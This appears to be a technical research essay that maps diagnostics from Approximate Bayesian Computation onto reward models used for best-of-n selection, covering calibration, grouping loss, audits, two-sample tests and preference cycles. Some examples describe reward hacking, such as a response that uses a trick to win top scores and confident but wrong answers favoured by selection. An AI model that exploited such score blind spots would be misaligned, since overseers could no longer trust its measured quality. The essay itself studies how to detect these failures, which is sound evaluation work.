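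The result is a lower bound because it misses variation within each region. Suppose that 80% of As and 40% of Bs show their working. Among responses with a prediction of 0.725, 80% of those that show their working are good, compared with 55% of those that don't. Splitting by this feature detects a grouping loss of 0.005, about a seventh of the true value of 0.037.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of familiar objects, and recalibration left the loss unchanged. One recalibrated network was still clearly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on a standard set of ordinary images. A language model that sorted questions by topic had detectable grouping loss on topics missing from its training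 data, but none on topics in that data.

None of these networks was a reward model. If the pattern holds for reward models, their grouping loss will tend to be largest on unusual responses, which strict selection and further training both tend to favour.

### Checking calibration where it matters

ABC users have two ways to stop an uninformative posterior from passing a calibration check. One is to test only on datasets that resemble the real one. Prangle and colleagues simulate many datasets, keep the 200 closest to the observed data, and check coverage on those. The parameter values that generated these 200 datasets do not follow the prior, so a method that returns the prior as its posterior fails the check. In the experiment with normal and skewed data, only tolerances up to about 0.28 passed this check.

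For a reward model, the natural counterpart is to check calibration among the responses that selection accepts. The earlier reward model is perfect except for one response in 1,000, which uses a trick to get a top score. If the model gives each of these responses a 0.99 probability of being good and none of them is, they add only about 0.001 to the calibration error over all responses but make up 63% of the winners under best-of-1,000. Developers have to repeat the test whenever n changes, because the winners change.

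However, this check doesn't detect insufficiency. Selection by score doesn't change the proportions within each level set, so a score that is exactly calibrated before selection is exactly calibrated afterwards. If a developer keeps only the As, Bs and Cs in the four-type example, the predictions of 0.725 and 0.8 are still correct. Prangle and colleagues warn of a similar problem in ABC, where any tolerance passes their diagnostics if the summary carries no information about a parameter.

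They suggest a way round this but leave open whether it is practical. One would choose test datasets that are close to the observed data *in full*, then run the inference with the summary alone. An insufficient summary should then fail the check, because the test cases share features that the inference ignores. For reward models, this would mean checking calibration among responses with similar texts, whatever their scores.

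### Tests that use more than the score

Modrák and colleagues recommend the other remedy, which is to use test quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameter. When inference returns the prior, the true value ranks too high in datasets with a high average and too low in datasets with a low one, so the errors cancel overall. Splitting the simulations by dataset average exposes the errors, but each part then has fewer simulations, and testing many parts produces false alarms. Reversing the ranking in one part is more efficient because the errors then add up.

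The same method works on a calibrated score. Among responses with a prediction of 0.725, As are good 17.5 percentage points more often than predicted and Bs 52.5 points less often. The average error is zero because there are three As for every B. If we reverse the sign of the error for Bs, the average becomes 26 points, and we would detect the miscalibration four times out of five with about 20 labelled responses. A developer who can't tell As from Bs, and has to group responses by whether they show their working, would need about 140.

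How should one choose the test quantity? Modrák and colleagues prove that one particular choice, the ratio of the correct posterior to the approximate one, detects any error whatever. Calculating it requires the correct posterior, so it is no use in practice. They suggest the likelihood of the data as a general substitute and tried it on a model with two unknown means:

- When the inference ignored all the data, the likelihood revealed the problem after a handful of simulations.
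- When it ignored one data point out of three, about 20 simulations were enough.
- When it ignored one out of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored point by itself exposed the error much sooner.

Reward models have no ready equivalent of this general-purpose test. The likelihood of a response would be its probability among good responses, and a developer who could calculate that would have little need for a reward model. Developers therefore have to guess which feature the score omits. The last of the three experiments suggests that testing for the suspected omission is much more useful than running a general test.

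*Multicalibration* requires a predictor to be calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection, ideally every subgroup that a program can identify efficiently. Perez-Lebel and colleagues credit the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018), who extended earlier work on fairness between groups. The three-level score fails this requirement if the collection includes "responses that show their working", but passes if the collection includes only groups by topic and length, and As and Bs are mixed three to one in every group.

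Multicalibration requires giving the predictor another input, because recalibration only maps each old score to a new one, so As and Bs with the same old score would still get the same new score.

### What people have measured

Published measurements of reward models mostly concern calibration, not grouping loss, and "calibration" doesn't always mean the same thing.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *InfAlign* that reward models are typically miscalibrated. They took a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, and plotted each score against its rank among the 100. By their definition, a calibrated model would give a straight diagonal line. For most prompts, the points lay well away from that line, and the distance varied by prompt.

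Their remedy replaces each response's score with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it beats. This puts all prompts on the same scale and removes the arbitrary constants. Training on these new scores, after a further transformation to suit best-of-n or a similar procedure, raised win rates by up to 8% over the best existing methods.

But this kind of calibration doesn't use human verdicts. A reward model that scored responses at random would pass once someone converted its scores to ranks. The median response gets 0.5 whether 1% or 90% of the responses to that prompt are good. The conversion also preserves ties and order, so it doesn't change the grouping loss.

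Park and colleagues measured the calibration of *process reward models*, which score a partly finished chain of reasoning, against real outcomes. They treated the score as the probability that the chain will end in a correct answer, and estimated the true probability by having the language model complete each chain many times and counting the correct answers. With one of the best open process reward models and six language models, the expected calibration error was 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems from AIME. Most of the error was overestimation.

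Miscalibration doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, but it matters when the score determines how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, which is 21 for p = 0.2. If the reward model's estimate of p is 0.6 instead, the formula gives 6 attempts, and the real chance of a success is only 74%.

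In tests by Park and colleagues, a small Llama model answered 48% of MATH500 questions correctly with 64 attempts at each. When the reward model's original scores set the number of attempts, the model got about one per question and its accuracy fell to 23%. Recalibrated scores, used cautiously, gave 46% accuracy with about two thirds as many attempts in total as the 64-attempt run.

Their experiments also contain indirect evidence of grouping loss. Standard recalibration methods, which apply the same score conversion to every problem, typically failed on AIME when fitted on other mathematics problems. Retraining the reward model to predict success rates worked better. This suggests that the same score corresponds to different success rates on different kinds of problem. The success rate also depends on which language model finishes the reasoning, and the reward model doesn't receive that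 as an input.

Retraining cut the calibration error for the small Llama model on AIME from 0.236 to 0.004. But that model solves an AIME problem in only 0.4% of its attempts, so a predictor that always outputs 0.004 would do about as well.

Calibration and accuracy seem to improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench for a 32-billion-parameter baseline that was 69.6% accurate. Of two reward models of the same size that predict a distribution over ratings, one had an error of 10.6% and was 81.0% accurate, and the other had an error of 5.2% and was 90.9% accurate.

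In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) evaluated many reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four responses. They converted each response's score r into a probability by dividing exp(r) by the sum of exp(r) over all four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in these tasks because a small slip can ruin the whole response.

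### The price of true labels

All these tests need true answers, which in ABC take only computing time to produce. Prangle and colleagues even reuse the simulations from the original analysis, treating 200 of them in turn as if they were the observed data. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) warn in *Simulation-Based Inference* that diagnostics may still take a significant part of the total computing budget, and that checks around one particular dataset usually take much more computing than checks that average over datasets.

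For reward models, people usually have to supply the correct answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes adding a penalty for miscalibration to the reward, but the penalty needs correct answers, which are typically unavailable for open-ended questions.

Estimating a frequency near one half to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 verdicts. A reliability diagram with ten bins therefore needs about 3,850, and separate diagrams for five subgroups need about 19,000 in total. The bins with the highest scores are the hardest to fill.

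The verdicts also have to follow the intended standard. Modrák and colleagues note that simulation-based calibration can't detect a difference between the simulator and the process that produced the real data. Checking calibration against human labels can similarly miss errors in the labels. If annotators approve 90% of Bs because those responses sound confident, a reward model that outputs 0.9 for both A and B is calibrated against the labels overall, among the accepted responses, and within each type.

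## Which checks can show what the score leaves out?

A perfectly calibrated score can still put good and bad responses together, so finding what it misses takes evidence from outside the score. ABC users get such evidence by checking their results on a statistic they held back, by adding a statistic to the summary, by varying the tolerance, or by comparing their output with a trusted sample. Each of these has a counterpart for reward-based selection. (Apart from the published examples, the counterparts are inferences.)

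### Auditing on a measure the reward did not use

A *posterior predictive check* tests whether a fitted model can reproduce the data. The user draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a dataset from each, and sees where the real data fall among the simulations. If, for example, the real data contain more genetic variety than 99.9% of the simulated datasets, the model is probably missing something.

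ABC accepts guesses whose simulations match the data on the summary, so new simulations from those guesses will tend to match on the same summary even if the model is wrong. Cornuet, Ravigné and Estoup (2010), in *Inference on population history and model checking*, therefore advise checking the model on statistics that the inference did not use, and choosing both sets of statistics before starting.

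They tried this on a simulated biological invasion in which two invasive populations had both come from a third, unsampled population. They ran ABC with only two candidate histories, both wrong, and it gave one of them a probability of 0.9999. They then simulated 10,000 datasets from that history's posterior and ranked the observed value of each of 24 statistics among its simulated values. None of the 12 statistics used in ABC fell in the most extreme 1% at either end, but three of the 12 unused ones did. All three compared the two invasive populations, whose relationship the false history got wrong. Under the true history, none of the 24 stood out.

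*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that when the same data are used to fit and check a model, the check's p-values tend to cluster around one half instead of spreading evenly, so misfits look milder than they are. An ABC study of a stomach bacterium, *Microevolution of Helicobacter pylori during Prolonged Infection of Single Hosts*, avoided this by checking its model on two statistics it had not used for fitting, the number of mutations per gene fragment and the length of the altered stretches. It found only minor differences between the model and the data.

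One check is to audit accepted responses on a measure that played no part in the reward, such as whether the final answer is right or whether the cited sources exist. The reward score can't serve as this check, because the rule accepted these responses for their high scores. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan ran this kind of audit on code, using hidden tests.

ABC compares its simulations with observed data. An audit needs a different standard of comparison, such as a sample of the reference model's responses that people have judged good. In the four-type example, the threshold r ≥ 1 gives a good rate of 75.0%, and the intended distribution has 77.3%. An auditor who only records whether each response is good would need about 2,500 verdicts to detect this difference. An auditor who checks facts and counts the confident but wrong responses (type B) would find 16.7% where the intended distribution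 has 4.1%, and about 30 responses would be enough. (Both figures assume that the intended rate is known. Unless stated otherwise, sample sizes here give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.)

Rare failures take more reading. The chance of seeing at least one failure among n responses, if a share p of them fail, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor must read 299 accepted responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of all accepted responses. If the failure occurs in one response out of 1,000, the auditor must read 2,995. An auditor who recognises only half of the failures needs 598 responses instead of 299. Samples of these sizes are enough to discover a failure, but not to show that selection caused it. Showing that selection raised a failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 responses from before selection and another 2,300 from after.

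An audit can also miss a lack of variety in a model's responses. Deistler and colleagues point out that an approximate posterior that has collapsed onto a single best-fitting value might pass a predictive check perfectly. Similarly, a model that gives the same excellent answer every time will pass an audit that judges responses one by one. In the Lean experiment, one trained model wrote 16 identical proofs for a problem, which nobody would have noticed from reading just one. The audit therefore needs at least one measure of variety across responses to the same prompt.

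Developers can run some checks before selecting any responses. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025) proposes one test to discard unsuitable models before inference and another to assess the chosen model afterwards. Both check whether the real data look like an outlier among simulated datasets. A developer could similarly check whether trusted responses look like outliers among the reference model's unfiltered responses. If they do, filtering is unlikely to produce many responses like them.

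### Adding a criterion

If a summary is sufficient, adding another statistic to it leaves the posterior unchanged. Joyce and Marjoram (2008), in *Approximately Sufficient Statistics and Bayesian Computation*, turned this fact into a test:

1. Run ABC with the current statistics and sort the accepted parameter values into bins.
2. Run it again with one more statistic.
3. For each bin, divide the new share of accepted values by the old share. If any ratio is further from one than chance would explain, keep the new statistic.

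Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, notes two limits of the test. It compares ABC's approximate posteriors, which may differ a lot from the exact ones if the tolerance is loose. It also works only for a single parameter, because filling the bins for several parameters at once would take too many simulations.

The obvious counterpart, adding a criterion to the acceptance rule and seeing whether the accepted distribution moves, is unreliable because irrelevant criteria move it too. Suppose a developer also requires an even number of words. That rejects about half of the responses that would have passed, so the new accepted distribution is about 0.5 away from the old one in total variation, although having an even number of words has nothing to do with quality. In ABC, a pure noise statistic doesn't change the posterior of θ because the noise is unrelated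 to θ, but in reward-based selection the added criterion is a property of the response being selected.

The test works better under the second reading of the correspondence, where the unknown is whether a response is good. The developer checks whether the share of good responses at a given score changes once they know which responses meet the criterion. In the four-type example, 72.5% of the responses with score 2 are good. If a program can check the final answer, the share is 90% among those that pass (the As) and 20% among those that fail (the Bs). Dividing these by 72.5% gives ratios of 1.24 and 0.28. For the even-word criterion, both ratios are one. Prangle's second limit doesn't matter here, since "good or bad" is a single unknown with two values.

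The developer first counts how many accepted responses the added criterion would remove, which takes no human labels. If it would remove hardly any, it is redundant at that level of strictness and needs no further testing. Otherwise, people have to judge responses that have the same score but fall on different sides of the criterion. As calculated earlier, this takes about 20 verdicts at score 2 if the criterion separates As from Bs, and more if it is only loosely related to the difference. This estimates the grouping loss along one chosen feature.

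Yu, Wu and Block used a method related to this test, in which they adjusted a reward score by penalizing unusual responses. Because they measured accuracy, they could tell that the penalty had improved the accepted distribution on school mathematics.

ABC users have found several faults in the original test. Nunes and Balding (2010) report in *On Optimal Selection of Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* that its result depends on the order in which the user tries the statistics and on the threshold for accepting one. They applied the test to 100 simulated sets of DNA sequences, with seven candidate statistics, one of them a random number. The test kept the random number in four datasets when the target was the mutation rate and in two when it was the recombination rate. It also left out the number of variable sites, the best single statistic for the mutation rate, in 25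 datasets. Their own two-stage method, which picks the statistics that give the smallest error on simulated datasets with known answers, made neither mistake.

*Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* (2011) adds that the test does not correct for being one of a sequence of tests. A developer who tries 20 irrelevant criteria, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter.

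More recently, Hoffmann and Onnela (2026) criticised the ratio itself in *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation*. They consider two bell-curve posteriors with the same centre and almost the same width. The ratio between the curves grows without limit in the tails, so the largest ratio is infinite even though the curves are practically identical. Hoffmann and Onnela prefer the KL divergence, which weights each difference by how probable it is. For reward-based selection, the better measure depends on which changes worry the developer. If a criterion triples the frequency of a response that occurs once in a million draws, the KL divergence is only about a millionth of a nat. A developer could reasonably ignore that change if the response has a quirk of style, but not if it contains a dangerous instruction.

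The result also holds only for the reference model that produced the responses. Hoffmann and Onnela constructed a problem in which the sample mean provides only 0.02 nats of information about the parameter under one prior but 0.98 nats under another. Similarly, a criterion that adds no information beyond the score for one language model may add a lot for its successor.

Finally, as with the calibration tests, somebody has to guess which feature the score omits.

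### Sweeping the strictness

ABC users often run their analysis at several tolerances. In the steel example of Sisson and colleagues, this showed that loose tolerances made the posterior too wide. Developers can also routinely test several values of n or the threshold before choosing one, provided they judge quality by something other than the reward score.

Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate the quality of best-of-n with a single label per prompt. The developer labels one randomly chosen response to each prompt, then draws more responses without labelling them to find the share u that score below the labelled one. Averaging the labels with the best-of-n weights given earlier, n · uⁿ⁻¹, gives the estimate, and the same labels can be used for every n.

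The estimates become noisy as n grows, because most of the weight falls on the few labelled responses that rank near the top. The average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1). Dividing the number of labels by this figure gives a rough equivalent number of labels on actual winners. For example, 1,000 labels on random responses are equivalent to about 121 labels on best-of-16 winners but only about 8 on best-of-256 winners.

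Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise by training a second model to predict the labels and using the real labels to correct its errors. In a synthetic test at n = 256 with a deliberately flawed predictor, the uncorrected estimate was off by 0.369, though its nominal 95% interval was only 0.004 wide. The corrected estimate was off by 0.003 on average, but its interval was 0.455 wide, compared with 0.052 at n = 8. A developer who plans to use a large n would probably do better to have people judge the winners at that n directly.

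Small declines in the good rate take many verdicts to detect. In the four-type example, the good rate is 49% with no selection, 75% at r ≥ 1 and 72.5% at r ≥ 2. Detecting the rise takes about 50 verdicts on each side, but detecting the decline takes about 4,900 at each threshold. Because every response that passes r ≥ 2 also passes r ≥ 1, comparing responses that score 1, of which 80% are good, with those that score 2 takes far fewer verdicts, about 500 at each score.

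A sweep can find a bad choice of strictness, but it does not reveal which distinctions the score fails to make. In ABC, a flat curve suggests that the tolerance is tight enough, though the summary may still be poor. A flat curve is even less reassuring for a reward score. In the earlier example, where correct and persuasive answers earned the same distribution of scores, 20% of the winners were wrong at every n, so the sweep would have shown a flat line and tuning n could not have lowered that rate.

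### Training a classifier to tell the difference

A *classifier two-sample test* (C2ST) compares two collections of examples by training a classifier on part of the data to predict which collection each example came from, then testing it on the rest. If both collections come from the same distribution, about half of the test predictions will be right. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) studied this method and suggested it for judging the output of generative models.

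Researchers in simulation-based inference use the test to compare approximate posteriors with exact ones, on problems where the exact posterior is available. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) used 10,000 samples from each. Amerio (2026) reports average accuracies between 0.50 and 0.56 in *GenSBI*, a software library for such inference, and calls them near-ideal.

To apply the test to reward-based selection, a developer trains the classifier to tell accepted responses from trusted examples. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

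½ + ½ · (total variation distance)

In the four-type example, the best possible classifier is 57% accurate for r ≥ 1 and 70% accurate for r ≥ 2. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the standard deviation of the accuracy on m test examples as 1/(2√m) when there is no difference between the samples. By that formula, it takes about 350 test responses to tell 57% from chance and about 35 to tell 70% from chance, not counting the responses used for training.

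An accuracy of 56% may therefore be more worrying here than in Amerio's benchmarks. It implies a total variation distance of at least 0.12. That is close to the 0.133 for the rule r ≥ 1, which makes the confident but wrong Bs four times as common as they should be.

Collecting the trusted examples takes the most work. They should be responses by the same reference model to the same prompts, because a classifier trained on human-written answers would learn to recognise human writing. In the four-type example, 49% of responses are good, so collecting 1,000 trusted examples takes about 2,000 verdicts. On prompts where only 5% of responses are good, it takes about 20,000.

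*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) warns that the test's power depends heavily on the classifier. A classifier that, like the reward model, can't distinguish As from Bs can still reach 54% for r ≥ 1, but only because the accepted responses include no Ds, which few developers would consider a problem. For the best rule based on the score, which accepts in proportion to mean goodness, the classifier scores exactly 50%, because the accepted and trusted collections contain the same shares of Cs, of Ds, and of As and Bs combined. Yet 14.8% of the accepted responses are Bs, compared with 4.1% of the trusted ones.

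A developer might well build the classifier from the same pretrained language model as the reward model, and the classifier could then have the same blind spots. Giving the classifier extra inputs, such as the result of a fact check, would make the test more independent of the reward model.

Accuracy is also a poor way to find rare failures. If 1% of accepted responses fail in a way that trusted ones never do, and the two groups otherwise match, the best possible accuracy at telling them apart is 50.5%. Distinguishing that from chance takes about 62,000 test responses. An auditor who knows what to look for has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure among 299 accepted responses.

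Part of the weakness comes from reducing each prediction to a yes or no. *L-C2ST* (2023) describes a variant that measures how far the predicted probabilities are from one half, and cites evidence that it detects more differences, particularly in high-dimensional data. The paper's own test is local. It checks the approximation at one particular dataset, so it can find an error that an average over many datasets could hide. For reward-based selection, a local test would check whether accepted and trusted responses differ for a particular prompt, which matters if selection works well on most prompts and badly on a few.

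### Does a held-out measure stay independent?

Critics can object that every held-out measure is also an imperfect summary. A fact check misses bad reasoning, and different judges can reach different verdicts. Once a developer uses a measure to select responses, selection will also start to favour those the measure scores too highly.

A held-out measure can give the correct average gain in true value even if it is no more accurate than the reward score, because its errors had no influence on the choice of responses. Suppose the score, the measure and true value are jointly Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score and the measure each have a correlation of 0.7 with true value, and their errors are independent. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 responses then raises true value by 1.76 on average and the measure by 1.23. Each unit of true value adds 0.7 to the measure on average,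 so the developer can divide 1.23 by 0.7 to recover the gain of 1.76.

Now suppose the developer selects by the sum of the score and the measure. True value rises by 2.03, but the measure rises by 2.16, which converts to an apparent gain of 3.09, about 50% more than the real gain. The selection rule is better, but the measure no longer works as a check, so the developer needs a new one.

A measure can lose its independence when a developer uses it to choose between selection rules, even if it never enters the reward. If a developer compares 20 rules that all have a true good rate of 70%, using 200 verdicts for each, the best will show a rate of about 76% by luck alone. Schweisthal and colleagues address this when choosing n by computing confidence bounds that hold for all the candidate values together. A simpler remedy is to evaluate the winning rule on fresh labels.

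Statisticians follow the same principle when they hold data back. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) proposed fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on another. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, divide the data into three parts, using one to train a generative model, one to determine how to sample from it, and one to check the samples. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the resulting p-values become calibrated as the sample sizes grow. A developer could similarly use separate sets of prompts to train the reward model, choose the strictness, and audit the result. Each part is smaller than the full dataset, however, and *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* notes that holding data out may reduce a check's power.

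An imperfect measure remains informative when it is not used for selection, provided its errors are independent of the score's errors. Separating the data does not guarantee this independence. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the Gaussian example, the audit shows a gain of 2.67 instead of 1.76, even though the measure played no part in selection. Such a correlation can easily arise when the same annotators supply the training comparisons and the audit verdicts, since they will overlook the same confidently stated mistakes both times. A different source of evidence, such as a program, a database or an expert with more time, is therefore more useful than a larger sample of the same kind of verdict.

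### Which diagnostics carry over?

The table covers the diagnostics discussed so far. The judgements about what transfers are inferences.

| Diagnostic | Transfers? | Counterpart for a reward score | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Yes | Stated probabilities against human verdicts | Overconfidence or underconfidence |
| Grouping-loss estimate (from research on classifiers) | Yes | Good rates among responses with similar scores, split by other features | Lost information related to those features |
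| Classifier two-sample test | Yes | Accepted responses against trusted ones | Any difference the classifier can recognise, harmful or not |
| Local classifier test | With changes | The same comparison for particular prompts | Differences that an average over prompts hides |
| Simulation-based calibration and coverage | With changes | Human verdicts in place of simulated truths | Miscalibration, but not lost information |
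| Coverage near the observed data | With changes | Calibration among accepted responses | Miscalibration where selection operates |
| Test quantities that use the data | With changes | Prediction errors with signs set by a suspected feature | Lost information about that feature |
| Predictive check on unused statistics | With changes | Audit on a measure kept out of the reward | Lost information, or harm from strict selection |
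| Outlier test before inference | With changes | Trusted responses against unselected ones | A reference model that rarely produces good responses |
| Joyce and Marjoram's test | With changes | Good rate at a fixed score, with and without a new criterion | Lost information about that criterion |
| Tolerance sweep | With changes | Independently measured quality against n or threshold | Selection that is too loose or too strict |
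| Acceptance rate compared with a reference curve | With changes | Pass rates of all responses and of good ones at each threshold | A threshold that selects for something other than quality |
| Plain against regression-adjusted ABC | With changes | Filtered model against trained model | Training that has missed its own target, but not a bad score |
| Simulated tests of model choice | With changes | Scores of labelled examples of each kind of behaviour | Kinds of behaviour that the score can't separate |
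| Predictive check on statistics already used | No | None, since accepted responses have high scores by design | In ABC, gross misfit |
| Power law for the acceptance rate | No | None, since a threshold cuts off a tail | In ABC, a model that can't match the summary |
| Likelihood as a general test quantity | No | None, since nobody can calculate a response's probability among good responses | In ABC, ignored data |
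| Adjustable correction for each summary | No | None, since a single score can't show which feature is at fault | In ABC, the summaries that the model can't match |

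## Do more criteria or richer reward models repair the loss?

When a check shows that a summary loses information, the natural remedy is to add more to it. ABC users have tried this for longer than reward-model developers have, and they have learned to draw on many features of the data while keeping the summary itself to a few numbers.

### How ABC users build a summary

*A Comparative Review of Dimension Reduction Methods in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Blum, Nunes and colleagues, 2012) describes the goal as a low-dimensional summary with minimal loss of information. Some methods, such as Joyce and Marjoram's test, select a few statistics from a list of candidates, while others combine the candidates into new statistics.

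Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, took the second approach and used ABC for an easier task: estimating the parameters accurately rather than recovering the whole posterior. They prove that if accuracy means a small squared error, the best summary is the posterior mean E[θ|D], which is one number per parameter. This is because ABC with a tolerance near zero pools all the datasets that share the observed summary. If that summary is the posterior mean, the pooled datasets all have the same posterior mean, so pooling leaves it unchanged.

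Where people need ABC, nobody can calculate the posterior mean, so Fearnhead and Prangle estimate it:

1. Run ABC with any plausible summary to find the region where the parameter probably lies. (This step is optional.)
2. Simulate many parameter values from that region, and a dataset from each.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the parameter from features of the dataset, of which there may be hundreds.
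4. Run ABC again with the regression's prediction as the summary.

The regression already gives an estimate, but the last step, ABC, adds a measure of uncertainty and corrects systematic errors. If the regression always predicts twice the true value, the summaries of the observed and simulated data are both doubled, so ABC still finds the right parameter by comparing them. Fearnhead and Prangle prove that, as the tolerance shrinks, ABC's posterior mean is at least as accurate as any other estimate from the same summary.

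In *Learning Summary Statistic for Approximate Bayesian Computation via Deep Neural Network*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2015) replaced the regression with a neural network that takes the raw data as input, so nobody has to propose features. They also proved that, if the summary is the exact posterior mean, the mean of ABC's output lies within ε of it. In tests on a model of magnetism and a time-series model, the learned summaries matched or beat summaries chosen on theoretical grounds.

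### What an average leaves out

Two datasets can have the same posterior mean and very different posteriors. One posterior might be concentrated near θ = 5, and the other split equally between values near 0 and 10. Both means are 5, so ABC with this summary returns the same blended posterior for both datasets. Fearnhead and Prangle note that a different measure of error would preserve a different feature, such as the median. To recover the whole posterior, Jiang and colleagues add the posterior means of more and more functions of θ. Adding the mean of θ² would be enough to separate these two datasets, since it is about 25 for the first and 50 for the second.

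This limit doesn't apply when the unknown is whether a response is good. If we count good as 1 and bad as 0, the posterior mean is the probability q that the response is good, and q determines the whole posterior. A reward model trained to minimize squared error on good-or-bad verdicts therefore estimates the right quantity.

A reward model trained on average ratings may not be. Suppose every judge gives one response 6 out of 10, while 60% of judges give another response 10 and the rest give it 0. Both average 6, so an accurate model of average ratings scores them equally. That is fine for a developer who wants a high average. A developer who wants answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable would want the first response, but no rule based on this score can favour it. (This comparison is an inference from the ABC results.)

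### The price of more criteria

Adding summaries makes ABC slower, because the acceptance rate falls roughly as εᵈ with d summaries. If each summary independently matches 10% of the time, ABC accepts one guess in ten with one summary and one in 100,000 with five.

A developer who requires responses to pass every item on a list also discards many samples. Five independent criteria, each passed half the time, leave 3% of samples, and ten leave 0.1%. Real criteria tend to overlap, so the loss is usually smaller.

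Fearnhead and Prangle's method suggests a way to use several criteria while rejecting fewer draws, by estimating q from all of them and accepting responses on that one estimate. In the four-type example, developers could add a fact check that A and C responses pass and B and D responses fail. If they require both a pass and a score of at least 1, they keep 50% of draws, and the distribution of accepted responses is 0.122 away from the intended one in total variation. If they instead use labels to estimate the good rate for each combination of score and fact-check result, and accept in proportion to that rate, they keep 54% of draws and match the intended distribution exactly.

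How developers combine the criteria matters as much as which criteria they add. If a developer gives one extra point for passing the fact check, A scores 3, B and C both score 2, and D scores 0. This breaks the tie between A and B but creates one between B and C, so the part of the error that no acceptance rule can remove falls only from 0.067 to 0.049 nats. A bonus of 1.5 points would remove it completely.

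Rubrics often add up separate scores, as do reward models with several *heads*, or separate outputs for qualities such as accuracy, safety and style. Both can reduce insufficiency if at least one part measures something the old score missed and the total doesn't merge it with something else. The weights also determine how much style can make up for a factual error, so changing them changes the target.

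### When annotators disagree

More detail can't fix every problem, because a single score sometimes can't express what annotators said. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates the two causes of error exactly. It describes a reward model as a *representation*, which turns a response into a list of numbers, followed by a small function that turns the list into a score.

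For a pair of responses, let p̄ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs with the same two representations, and let Δr be the difference in scores. The *excess loss* is how much worse the reward model predicts choices than someone who knows p̄ for every pair. It equals

E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))]

The first term is the information that the representation loses by merging different responses. It resembles the grouping loss, except that it concerns annotators' preferences rather than whether responses are good. If annotators can't tell confident wrong answers from right ones, this term can be zero while the score is still insufficient. The second term is the loss from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score.

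Their example of the second problem has three responses. Annotators prefer the first to the second by 2 to 1, the second to the third by 2 to 1, and the third to the first by 2 to 1. This can happen even when each annotator is consistent, for instance if a third of them rank the responses 1-2-3, a third 2-3-1 and a third 3-1-2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 2 to 1 require a score difference of ln 2. The three differences would then add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, which makes the expected log loss 0.057 nats per comparison higher than it would be with the true preference probabilities.

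Dong and colleagues argue that richer representations reduce the first term but can increase the second, because they reveal more cycles. They prove a slightly weaker claim, that as the representation gains detail, the mean squared difference between p̄ and p̃ never rises and a lower bound on the disagreement term never falls.

They tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the dimension of the representation increased, the first term fell and the second rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

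Despite that last result, a more detailed representation can't increase the total loss if the fit is perfect, because the reward model can always give equal scores to the responses that a coarser representation merged. In the three-response example, the best possible total loss is the same whether or not the representation merges two of the responses. Any increase at high dimensions must therefore come from how the scores were fitted (an inference from the paper's formula). Real training is imperfect too, so an intermediate dimension may still be the practical choice.

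### How common are preference cycles?

A *Condorcet cycle* is a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if no such cycle exists. It also proves that, in a standard model of random rankings with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

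If three annotators each rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is above 99%.

The theorem shows that cycles are likely to exist, but a cycle somewhere among 300 responses may add little to a reward model's error. If the majorities in a cycle are 51%, equal scores add only 0.0002 nats per comparison to the loss, about 280 times less than when the majorities are 2 to 1. Real annotators also agree far more than random rankings do, at least about very good and very bad responses.

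Some evidence comes from real votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found more cyclic structure in these votes than sampling noise would produce.

Using language models as annotators doesn't avoid the problem. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. In nearly all cases, the choices contained inconsistencies that no single ordering with random noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and option order were held fixed. A mixture of several orderings often predicted the choices better.

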